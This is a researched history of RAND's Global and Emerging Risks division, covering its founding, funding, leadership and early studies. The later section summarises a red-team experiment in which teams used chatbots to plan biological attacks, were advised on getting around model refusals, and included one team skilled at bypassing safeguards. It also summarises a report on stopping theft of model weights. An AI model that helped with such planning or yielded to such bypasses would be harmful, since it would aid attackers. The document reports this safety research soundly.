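# The founding of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division

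## What was RAND when Jason Matheny took over, and what did he want it to do?

Global and Emerging Risks is a research division of RAND, an American nonprofit that studies policy questions, mainly for government agencies. Jason Matheny, an economist and former intelligence official, created the division after he became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022. RAND says the division studies artificial intelligence, biological threats, climate change and competition between major powers. The division now has centers on AI and security, on China, and on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work.

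RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND (short for "research and development"), a research effort that the US Army Air Forces funded, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. By RAND's own account, it is best known for its early work on computing and for the theories of nuclear deterrence its analysts developed during the Cold War. It later moved into health, education and other domestic policy. It does classified research for the government but publishes most of its studies for free.

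RAND earned $382.3 million from contracts and grants in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2022, about three months into Matheny's tenure, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Federal agencies supplied 87% of the US portion. By fiscal 2025, the federal share had risen to 92% and total revenue was $555.7 million, according to that year's statements.

### Why RAND mostly studies what its sponsors ask

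RAND sorts its research into divisions. Some cover a field, such as health, or education, employment and infrastructure. Others serve the armed forces and the Department of Homeland Security, and do most of their work through federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. An FFRDC is a research center that an outside organisation runs for a government sponsor under a long-term contract. It can be part of a division, as the Army's center is part of RAND's Army Research Division, according to RAND's *About Arroyo*.

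RAND manages four FFRDCs. The sums below come from a disclosure RAND (2022) made to a congressional committee, and the subjects come from RAND's description of the centers.

| FFRDC | Sponsor | Contract value, fiscal 2021 | Some of its subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Research Institute | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $67.9 million | Defence strategy, intelligence methods, weapons acquisition |
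| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Department of Homeland Security | $64.6 million | Disaster preparedness, threat studies, regulation |
| Project AIR FORCE | US Air Force | $53.4 million | Aerospace power, force operations, technology |
| Arroyo Center | US Army | $39.9 million | Doctrine, training, recruiting |

Together they came to about $226 million, well over half of what RAND earned from all contracts and grants the following year.

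Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC gets more access to government data, staff and facilities than an ordinary contractor. In return, it must work objectively, avoid conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025), by MITRE, another nonprofit that runs such centers, describes this last restriction more broadly, saying that a center cannot compete with industry for government work except when bidding to run an FFRDC or working under a sponsoring agreement.

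The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-3 Using an FFRDC* (2026) also requires that all work agencies place with a center fall within its purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. The Army's center can study many subjects, but they must be relevant to the Army.

The contracts are long. In September 2021, Defense Daily reported a $347 million Air Force contract, running to March 2027, that RAND won without competition. But RAND can't simply spend the value of a contract as it likes. When the Pentagon awarded the National Defense Research Institute a $417 million contract, it committed no money at signing and named the topic areas itself, including acquisition, cyber and intelligence, and naval forces, GovConWire reported. In the Arroyo Center's annual report for 2021, RAND said that the Army's leaders had made "People First" their top priority and that some of the questions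 they brought to RAND reflected this. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics.

Working for sponsors has clear advantages, since analysts learn a sponsor's problems from the inside and somebody is waiting for the answer. It works less well for dangers that are no particular sponsor's responsibility, or that no sponsor has yet thought to ask about. An Air Force office has an obvious reason to commission a study of AI in targeting, but much less reason to commission one on engineered pandemics.

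RAND pays for work on questions of that kind with donations and a modest endowment, which it uses for projects "either too new or too urgent to attract traditional client support". In fiscal 2022, contributions came to $14.8 million, about one dollar for every 26 from contracts and grants, and donors left only $401,000 of it unrestricted. RAND drew another $11.9 million from funds its board had set aside.

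Money of this sort had already paid for some work on AI and catastrophe. Michael Rich, Matheny's predecessor, launched a project on the security risks of the coming decades, and RAND's *Security 2040* (2018) attributes the project's funding to gifts from supporters and income from operations. One of its first studies was Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Cold War deterrence rested on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after an attack, which left neither with much reason to strike first. AI might weaken that confidence by helping a country track and target its rival's nuclear forces. According to the announcement *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), Geist and Lohn thought AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take apocalyptic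 risks. *Military Applications of AI* (Morgan, Boudreaux, Lohn and colleagues, 2020) examined the ethics of AI in war. Matheny thus inherited researchers who knew the subject, though RAND had no division devoted to it.

### Matheny's route to RAND

Matheny came to national security from public health. In RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from his first weeks in the job, he recalled finding a World Bank figure in his university library showing that some 2.5 million people, most of them children, were dying each year of vaccine-preventable diseases. Several years later he was working on HIV prevention in India when news broke that scientists had synthesised the polio virus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it now looked like a matter of time before somebody could rebuild that virus.

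Matheny began reading about biotechnology and risk, and wrote to Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall, a former RAND researcher, had warned early about the field, and he invited Matheny to meet in Washington. Matheny also worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he studied risks to human survival.

In 2009 Matheny joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies. He worked on detecting biological weapons, later ran the agency's Office of Anticipating Surprise, and became its director in 2015. While at IARPA, he also oversaw a forecasting experiment that combined the judgments of tens of thousands of ordinary people to predict world events. He has kept his interest in forecasting, and Global and Emerging Risks now includes a RAND Forecasting Initiative.

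Matheny then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, a think tank on AI and other new technologies, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. From March 2021 to June 2022 he led White House policy on technology and national security. RAND's trustees chose him from about 200 candidates, and RAND (2022) announced in June that he would become its sixth president on 5 July.

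The August profile opens with Matheny's three priorities: making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster, and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the shrinking role of facts and analysis in public life. On competitiveness, he pointed to the economists, linguists and political scientists whom RAND had assembled during the Cold War to understand the Soviet Union, and said the country needed the same depth on China. He also spoke of Americans left behind in income, schooling and health, and of climate change and ageing. He hoped his own legacy would be to have reduced the risk of human extinction, even if only by a tiny fraction of a percent.

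### The $100,000 virus and the $1 billion vaccine

To explain why technology worried him, Matheny said that synthesising a new virus from scratch costs $100,000, while developing a vaccine costs more than $1 billion. He called this 10,000-fold difference the cost asymmetry between offence and defence, and added that nobody knew how to fix it.

He named no source for the $100,000, but it matches a well-known case in which David Evans and Ryan Noyce, working in Canada, rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature. Michigan Public (2018) reported that the team ordered the DNA from a commercial firm for about $100,000, and Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* gave the same figure "plus labor". If the number comes from this case, it covers only the DNA. It leaves out salaries, a working laboratory, Evans's long experience with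 poxviruses, and whatever an attacker would have to spend to turn a virus into a weapon. Horsepox is also harmless to people, and the team was copying a known virus, which is a different task from designing a new and dangerous one.

The $1 billion is better supported as a round number. *Drug versus vaccine investment* cites a 2002 estimate of up to $700 million to develop and license a vaccine, which general inflation alone would raise to about $1.1 billion by 2022. *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* gives a larger figure, at least $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion, but that covers more than one epidemic vaccine, and only as far as phase 2a, a middle stage of human trials. Development is also only part of the cost of defence. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* includes the costs of staff, training, cold storage, transport and monitoring.

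So Matheny was comparing the cost of materials for one laboratory step with the cost of fully developing a medical product. The ratio depends heavily on that choice. Suppose an attacker needed $10 million to cover staff, equipment, testing and a means of spreading the virus. The ratio would fall by 99%, to 100 to 1, though offence would still be far cheaper. The horsepox case is also an awkward example of the cost of offence, because the $100,000 was spent on defence. The University of Alberta's *Creation of synthetic horsepox virus could lead to more effective smallpox vaccine* (2018) explains that a drug company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, funded the synthesis as vaccine research.

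Relative cost is also a poor guide to who would prevail. A $1 billion vaccine program would cost about three dollars per US resident, and the resulting vaccine would protect against the virus no matter who used it. But an attacker can choose a virus for which no vaccine exists, and the defender cannot know in advance which one. That seems a better reason for concern than the cost ratio. Speed also matters. According to an article in War on the Rocks, mRNA technology lets scientists design a countermeasure within hours of sequencing a pathogen, but detecting the attack and getting doses to people remain hard.

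The example does show that a small group could pay for the DNA, while developing a vaccine takes a government or a large company. Companies have little reason to develop a product they may never sell. Matheny had written about this problem long before he came to RAND. *Incentives for biodefense countermeasure development* (Matheny 2007), which he co-wrote, found that drugs and vaccines existed for only a fraction of biological threats and that federal incentives had drawn too little investment from industry. It called on Congress to expand BioShield, the federal programme for buying such products. A year later, *Cost/success projections for US biodefense countermeasure development* (Matheny, Mair and Smith 2008) surveyed the drugs and vaccines then in clinical trials and related the government's funding to its chances of getting the ones it needed.

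### The statement to the House intelligence committee

On 28 February 2023 Matheny appeared before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, alongside the heads of other research organisations. In his statement, *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he began with Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, and mentioned that RAND was expanding its research on China. He then turned to synthetic biology (the design and construction of genetic material and organisms) and AI, the two threats he thought deserved more attention.

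Matheny singled out biotechnology and AI because they were advancing quickly and had many uses. Both could transform medicine, manufacturing and energy. But new biological tools could let a state, a group or one person build viruses able to kill many millions, on purpose or by accident, and new AI tools could produce cyber weapons and disinformation on an unprecedented scale.

He thought the intelligence agencies were badly placed to follow any of this. Much of the progress came from companies, which US intelligence often did not watch, and it moved faster than government policy and organisation. The people able to assess it worked mostly in the private sector and had seldom dealt with national security. Analysts also lacked the signs they usually look for, because a laboratory doing harmful work may look just like one doing useful work, and an accident may look like an attack.

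Matheny made six proposals:

- Raise the priority of emerging technologies, especially synthetic biology and AI, in the documents that direct intelligence collection.
- Require an intelligence strategy for science and technology, with far more collection on companies and public bodies in authoritarian states.
- Build partnerships with universities and industry, and identify hundreds of leading private-sector scientists and engineers who could get security clearances and advise the government.
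- Strengthen the agencies' ability to produce formal assessments of world trends in both fields, covering supply chains, talent and the risk of misuse.
- Share classified technical intelligence with allies, meaning the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea.
- Plan how to disclose authoritarian governments' violations of technology norms and treaties, including when to declassify the evidence.

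All six concern what the intelligence agencies should collect, assess and share. None would have regulated the companies building AI. Matheny also discussed his two threats separately and did not raise the possibility that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, which later became the subject of one of the division's first studies.

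## How was the division created, and why was it made separate?

RAND seems to have created Global and Emerging Risks without a public announcement. The division probably took shape in late 2023, and it existed by January 2024. RAND calls two centers "inaugural", the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) and the Meselson Center. TASP studied how AI, biotechnology and other dual-use technologies (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) change competition and threats between countries. The Meselson Center worked to reduce risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. It shares its name with Matthew Meselson, a biologist who urged the Nixon administration to support a treaty against biological weapons.

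### When the pieces appeared

Matheny had set up some parts of the future division within a year of arriving. After Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at his discretion, he launched a technology policy training programme and a research fund. In the first part of an interview he gave that June, ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, he invited applications for a new Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. Fellows would choose their own work for about 80% of their time and spend the rest on policy analysis for officials.

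The name "Technology and Security Policy" was in use by mid-2023, but there is no firm evidence of a center until some months later. According to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a conference biography, the center's founding director was Alstott, a scientist who had worked at IARPA and the White House, as Matheny had. When Alstott testified to Congress on 19 September 2023, the witness list in the Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight's *Advanced Technology* (2023) listed him only as a senior information scientist. This is a weak sign that the center did not exist yet, since a witness list may leave out a second title.

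The earliest firm evidence of the division is a study of AI and biological attacks that RAND published in January 2024. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thanked Jim Mitre as vice president for Global and Emerging Risks and Alstott as director of the technology center. RAND publicised the study on 25 January in its newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024).

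The acknowledgements also help to narrow the date. A quality manager from RAND's National Security Research Division gave the final management review to a paper on the study's method, published in 2023. By the time the full study was ready, Global and Emerging Risks had its own quality manager, who coordinated the final review, although the older division still took part. The new division therefore probably acquired its own staff and procedures between the two publications. A copy of RAND's site map kept by Silktide, a company that tests websites, shows that the division was listed alongside the older ones by 17 April 2024.

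The founding of the Meselson Center is harder to date. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, published after October 2023, names Sella Nevo as the center's director. In 2024 RAND published a Meselson Center study that described the center as part of the division.

Mitre is the first head of the division named in RAND's publications. According to RAND (2026), he had spent more than a decade at the Pentagon, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy and advised the deputy secretary on data and AI. He had also run RAND's programme on international security and defence policy.

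RAND had used a similar name before. Its *Andrew Parasiliti Named Director of Center for Global Risk and Security* (2014) announced that a journalist and foreign policy specialist would run the center. That center has no evident link to the division.

### The case for a separate division

RAND explained its reasons in *Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division (GER)*, an October 2024 advertisement for a deputy to Mitre. It argued that global and emerging risks exceed the responsibility of any one nation, let alone any one government or department. The division would be a "crossroads" for RAND's research on them, drawing on experts from across the organisation.

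Risks of that kind fit badly with RAND's usual reliance on sponsors. Matheny told ChinaTalk that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results. RAND's analysts tell sponsors when they think a question is the wrong one, but he estimated that they persuade the sponsor only about a third of the time.

Matheny's main example was China. In the second part of the interview, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023) reported that RAND had about 30 China specialists, compared with a little under 100 Soviet specialists at the height of the Cold War. Matheny wanted to reach the Cold War number and said a shortage of flexible funding was one obstacle. The government paid for a lot of military analysis of China but much less work on how the Chinese bureaucracy makes decisions. Yet he thought RAND's studies of Kremlin decision-making had probably been its most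 important work on the Soviet Union.

He illustrated the point with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Its laboratories wanted prestige, job security and interesting problems that would attract good scientists, so they developed pathogens that made no strategic sense. An analyst who assumed the Soviet state was acting rationally would have missed this.

A few months after the interview, Matheny put part of a second Open Philanthropy gift towards a new China center, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). RAND's *International Chairs* describes the center's current focus as China's internal politics and decision-making, its social and economic problems, and nonmilitary competition. The division was using flexible money to study a question that government sponsors had neglected, as Matheny had hoped it would.

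The stronger argument for a new division, rather than a center inside an existing one, was that the subjects belonged to several divisions at once. In the interview, Matheny listed five such areas: China, technology, climate and energy, the health of democracies, and inequality. Only the first three got centers in Global and Emerging Risks, so cutting across divisions was not enough. The 2024 advertisement described all three in terms of the scale of possible harm: "catastrophic threats to humanity" from technology, "competition without catastrophe" with China, and extreme effects of climate change.

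Matheny was also wary of reorganising RAND, because structural changes would affect 2,000 people and mistakes would be hard to undo. He preferred many small experiments, and said that RAND already had at least a dozen business and operating models running side by side. A new division was a fairly cautious change by that standard. RAND hires and mentors its researchers in departments and runs their projects in divisions, so researchers could work on the new division's projects without leaving their departments.

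Asked what he would study if he had a year to run a research team himself, Matheny chose guardrails for AI and synthetic biology, modeled on the controls that let countries use nuclear energy while limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He also recalled that some early RAND employees declined pensions because they expected to die in a nuclear war before they retired. He thought many people working on AI, biosecurity and Taiwan felt a similar urgency.

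### The 2024 structure

By October 2024 the division had four research centers: TASP, the Meselson Center, the China Research Center and the Center for Climate and Energy Futures. It also housed RAND's international chairs, senior researchers responsible for a country or region. Today they cover China, Russia and Eurasia, Korea, and Israel, and another chair covers strategy and diplomacy. The Taiwan post is vacant. A philanthropic advisory board advised on research areas, and the division's leaders were expected to help raise money.

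More surprisingly, the division also ran seven centers devoted to research methods:

- applied network analysis
- causal inference
- gaming
- qualitative and mixed methods
- scalable computing
- forecasting
- long-range policy, at the Frederick S. Pardee Center

Most of these methods are useful for almost any subject, so the centers fit the idea of a crossroads better than that of a specialist unit on catastrophe. Some, however, are especially relevant to catastrophe. Matheny recalled that Andrew Marshall of the Office of Net Assessment considered war games RAND's most important methodological contribution, because they showed decision-makers that their assumptions were unrealistic.

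Another RAND method, decision-making under deep uncertainty, is meant for problems where nobody can produce reliable probabilities. Analysts look for policies that would work reasonably well across many possible futures. Matheny applied this to AI. Experts disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive and what form they will take, but he thought safety testing, better laboratory security and caution about releasing models openly would help in many of these futures. He singled out open release because a developer cannot take a model back after discovering a problem.

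### The catastrophic risk study that came from elsewhere

Some of RAND's work on catastrophe stayed outside the new division. On 31 October 2024, RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced a 236-page *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. The assessment covers risks that could seriously harm or set back civilisation, which is very close to the division's own subject. Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues produced it in RAND's Homeland Security Research Division, through the federally funded center that serves the Department of Homeland Security.

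The researchers studied six hazards: supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, nuclear war, and AI. For each one, they examined the causes, how the risk might change over the next decade, and what people had done or could do about it. They considered several kinds of harm, including deaths, damage to ecosystems, and the breakdown of societies, and chose not to focus on probabilities. They thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction.

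Moon and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. An AI system might give an attacker useful information, pursue a badly specified goal, or make errors that people struggle to detect. Any of these could contribute to a pandemic, a nuclear war or the failure of critical infrastructure. Moon and colleagues also considered "global human disempowerment", in which humanity as a whole would lose its power over events.

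The assessment complicates RAND's case for a separate division. It drew on the framework in a federal law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, so the government was evidently interested in the subject, and RAND could study it through an ordinary sponsor. The argument that neglected questions need a separate division is stronger for research that RAND wants to start on its own and continue for years. RAND says much of the work at the division's AI center is now donor-supported research of this kind.

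The division's remit was also narrower than its name suggests. In 2024 it had centers covering pandemics, climate change and AI, but none for supervolcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war. Supervolcanoes and asteroids are natural hazards rather than emerging ones, and RAND had studied nuclear war since its early years, so there was less need to create a center for it.

Still, a project's division is a poor guide to where the expertise lies. The assessment came from another division, but some of the same people have worked in both. Henry Willis, who worked on the assessment, now leads research on biological risk and resilience at the Global and Emerging Risks division's AI center, according to RAND's *Staff*. Nidhi Kalra, another researcher on the assessment, now directs the Pardee Center.

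### Did the mission change?

RAND advertised the associate director's job again in March 2026, in *Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division*. The two advertisements are useful to compare because they are for the same post.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on "the most consequential challenges to civilization and global security" | Help decision-makers with the "national security and geopolitical implications" of such challenges |
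| Research centers | TASP; Meselson; China; climate and energy | AI, security and technology; geopolitics of artificial general intelligence; China; US grand strategy; climate and energy |
| Methods centers | Seven | Two: forecasting and the Pardee Center |
| Expertise wanted | AI, synthetic biology, China or climate | National security or technology policy |

The later advertisement doesn't mention catastrophic threats to humanity. RAND seems to have changed the language quite suddenly. Only weeks earlier, *Vice President and Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division*, RAND's advertisement for the division's top job, still described centers "focused on catastrophic risks" and mentioned "growing biological threats". By March, RAND was writing about "the biotechnology revolution" instead, which sounds more like an opportunity.

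The new wording is weak evidence that the division's mission changed. RAND kept using the 2024 mission statement in the biographies of the division's new leaders, Matan Chorev and Hila Levy. The division's main page still refers to challenges to civilisation and growing biological threats, without the phrase about national security and geopolitics. If RAND had deliberately abandoned the old mission, it would probably have removed it from the director's biography. The March advertisement also dropped the 2024 requirements on diversity and inclusion, so RAND may have been revising its language more widely, perhaps with a new administration in mind.

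RAND's descriptions of the division can show how it wanted applicants and officials to see the division at the time, but not what the researchers worked on or why the wording changed. The changes in the division's centers are better evidence, and they show more attention to geopolitics. By early 2026 RAND had added a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, which Joel Predd now directs, and by March it had added one on US grand strategy.

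Still, national security was part of the division from the beginning. TASP was already studying competition between countries, and Mitre had come from the Pentagon. The later additions also didn't replace work on catastrophe. In autumn 2026, RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* featured both a paper on US strategy for superintelligence, which discussed how the country could secure a geopolitical advantage, and an interview on biosecurity in the age of AI.

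### The merger and the new leaders

On 1 October 2025, RAND merged TASP and the Meselson Center into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND said in the newsletter announcing the merger that CAST would combine policy analysis with technical expertise. The two centers' work had overlapped from early on. TASP's subjects included biotechnology, and the Meselson Center, despite its focus on biological threats, had produced RAND's main study of how to protect AI models from theft. AI and biology were also becoming more connected as companies and universities built AI tools for designing proteins and other biological material.

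Nevo, who had directed the Meselson Center, became CAST's founding director. Biology remained a large part of the work after the merger, although the new name put AI first. CAST studies how to detect outbreaks early and protect essential workers and services during them. It also studies "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which might endanger people, animals and plants. CAST also covers AI security, energy, computing power and technology law. One project aims to build AI analysts that can do CAST's own research.

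On 12 January 2026 RAND promoted Mitre, the division's first known head, to senior vice president and chief research officer, responsible for leading RAND's research in the United States and setting its priorities. He had led Global and Emerging Risks for at least two years. The promotion gave Mitre, who had helped to build the division, a say over all the others, including those that work mainly for government sponsors.

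On 12 March 2026 RAND appointed his successor, Matan Chorev, who also came from inside the division, having joined a year earlier as its deputy director. Chorev had been second-in-command of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state on strategy. The new associate director, Hila Levy, had worked on science and technology at the National Security Council and on the oceans and polar regions at the White House science office. She also commands an Air Force Reserve intelligence squadron. The division's top job now included substantial fundraising, and RAND had asked applicants for a proven record of raising money from philanthropists.

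## What did the division study first, and what did it find?

The division's first AI studies dealt with misuse. In one, researchers tested whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. In another, they worked out how an AI company could keep thieves from copying its models.

The attack study probably began before the division existed, because the teams were already at work in August 2023. RAND lists it under both Global and Emerging Risks and the Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, which belonged to the older National Security Research Division. Donations and operating income paid for it.

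### Can a chatbot help plan a biological attack?

RAND published a preliminary report in October 2023. According to RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a newsletter from that month, large language models (the technology behind chatbots) had produced output that could help someone plan a biological attack. But the researchers did not yet know whether the models added anything to what people could easily find online.

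*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) gave the full results in January 2024. They came from a red-team study, in which experts play an adversary, with 45 researchers from RAND and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The study needed a comparison group to answer its question.

The main comparison involved 12 teams of three people. Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, featuring a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies, and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a model the researchers called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. The researchers assigned the teams at random and did not name the models.

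Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Most teams included a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to working with language models. They could not use the dark web, printed material or sources in languages other than English. Their instructions included advice on getting around a model's refusals.

Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four of them scored the biology and the other four scored the operations. They scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest score explained it first, followed by the one who gave the highest, and everyone scored the plan again after the discussion.

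Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into a measure of viability by multiplying them and taking the square root. This penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. A plan that scores 3 on both gets a 3, but one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

| Tools | Biology | Operations | Viability | Difference in viability from internet only | p-value |
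|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both model groups together | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of these came close. Teams with a model did slightly worse on average, but chance could easily explain that. No plan reached 7, the lowest score the experts counted as satisfactory.

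Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams on one scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Even with a model's help, they produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The third team was skilled at getting around models' safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. But only four experts scored it, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With the same reduction, it would have ranked second. The researchers attributed the team's success to careful reading of published research, with little help from the model.

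### How much can 12 plans show?

The people on a team seem to have mattered more than the tools they had, so a small effect of the tools would be hard to detect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could have detected a change of about one point. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of using a model, from about 1.25 points worse to 0.8 points better. At the top of that range, the average plan would have scored about 4.3, which is still "problematic" on the experts' scale. The results are therefore good evidence against a large benefit from these models but only weak evidence against a small one.

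Mouton and colleagues put their conclusion more strongly, writing that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. They conceded that they had not measured how far the models fell short, and that the next generation might be able to plan one.

The safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so the teams using it often went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues did not test models without safeguards or models retrained to help an attacker. The experiment therefore measured how much the public versions would help an attacker, which may be less than the models could.

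The experiment also covered only planning. An attacker would still have to do the laboratory work, which is a reason to worry less about a good plan. But a model might help with laboratory work too, and the experiment could not have detected that.

### The House Science Committee's objection

On 14 December 2023, between the two reports, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for a new AI Safety Institute. Republican chairman Frank Lucas, senior Democrat Zoe Lofgren and the leaders of two subcommittees signed the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

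The letter was about which outside groups NIST would pay for research. Its text named none of them, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that RAND was one, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. In a footnote, the committee's leaders gave a recent RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. This must have been the preliminary report, because the full one had not come out. A later copy of the story, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), adds that RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick accused the committee of misrepresentation.

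The complaint was partly fair, since no journal had reviewed the report. RAND relies on its own review. For the January report, Mouton and colleagues thanked three peer reviewers and a terrorism scholar who had read it in detail. Three of these four were RAND employees or adjuncts. The other, Michael Gilmore, had run operational testing at the Pentagon. The review was serious but largely in-house, and it missed at least one mistake, though not one that affects the experiment. To show how rare biological terrorism is, Mouton and colleagues gave 36 attacks out of 209,706 as 0.0001%, when the correct figure is about 0.017%.

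The preliminary report's bigger weakness was that RAND published examples of alarming output before it had anything to compare them with. A journal's reviewers might well have asked for the comparison first. RAND published it three months later, and the result was less alarming than the examples. It also gave little immediate support to the concerns of Matheny, who had pushed for research on AI and biology. Mouton and colleagues even cited the committee's announcement of its letter as support for developing better ways to measure AI risks.

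### Protecting the models themselves

A company's safeguards work only while the company controls the model. Anyone who copies the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, addressed this risk. RAND announced the report on 30 May in *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). The Meselson Center produced the report, and donors paid for all of it. Matheny co-wrote an interim version in 2023.

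Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. Nevo and colleagues cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). They focused on weights partly because these are easier to guard than a model's design, which many engineers need to know and one person could remember. The weights of a leading model took up terabytes, so a company had some chance of noticing if someone copied them.

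Nevo and colleagues interviewed specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to breaking in with weapons. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and asked the specialists how feasible each method was for each class. They described five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes the defences from the levels below it, and usually adds defences against methods that its attackers could plausibly use but weaker attackers could not.

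| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
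| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Level 2 is not designed to deal with insiders, whom Nevo and colleagues considered one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. The company keeps the model's weights on guarded servers, encrypts them in transit and logs sensitive activity. These measures do little to stop an engineer with a grudge from selling the model, because the engineer has permission to use the servers.

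At level 3, the engineer can work with the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and staff and automated systems monitor for unusual behaviour. If one layer fails, another should still protect the weights. The same measures help against an outsider who has stolen the engineer's password, because the outsider would be logged in as the engineer.

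Level 4 is designed for attackers who have found software flaws that nobody else knows about, so it moves the most important controls into hardware. One such control limits how fast data can leave the system. At one megabyte per second, for instance, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days. Some of the specialists thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

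Nevo and colleagues concluded that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that any company trying to would probably need help from national security agencies. The specialists largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The highest levels, where a theft would matter most to national security, are therefore the least certain. All the levels are also based on expert judgment and past attacks on other systems, because nobody had built a system to each level and tried to break in.

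AI companies contributed from the start. Of the 32 people interviewed, 14 were senior staff at companies developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Several companies had already promised to tighten security as their models became more dangerous, but Nevo and colleagues noted that their policies lacked concrete plans. RAND's security levels gave companies and officials a shared scale. Google DeepMind used it in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended security in line with specific RAND levels for models with certain dangerous abilities.

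### Did RAND change its mind about AI and biology?

The finding of no significant difference applied to models from summer 2023, and RAND's researchers did not treat it as final. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, a commentary in *Nature*, two RAND researchers and three from Johns Hopkins urged governments to decide faster which risks mattered most and how to test for them.

In a 2025 RAND paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that current models did increase the risk of biological weapons. They thought earlier assessments had relied too heavily on the idea that laboratory skills are hard to pass on in words. They supported their argument with examples of what models could explain, so it does not overturn the 2024 experiment, which compared teams and covered only planning.

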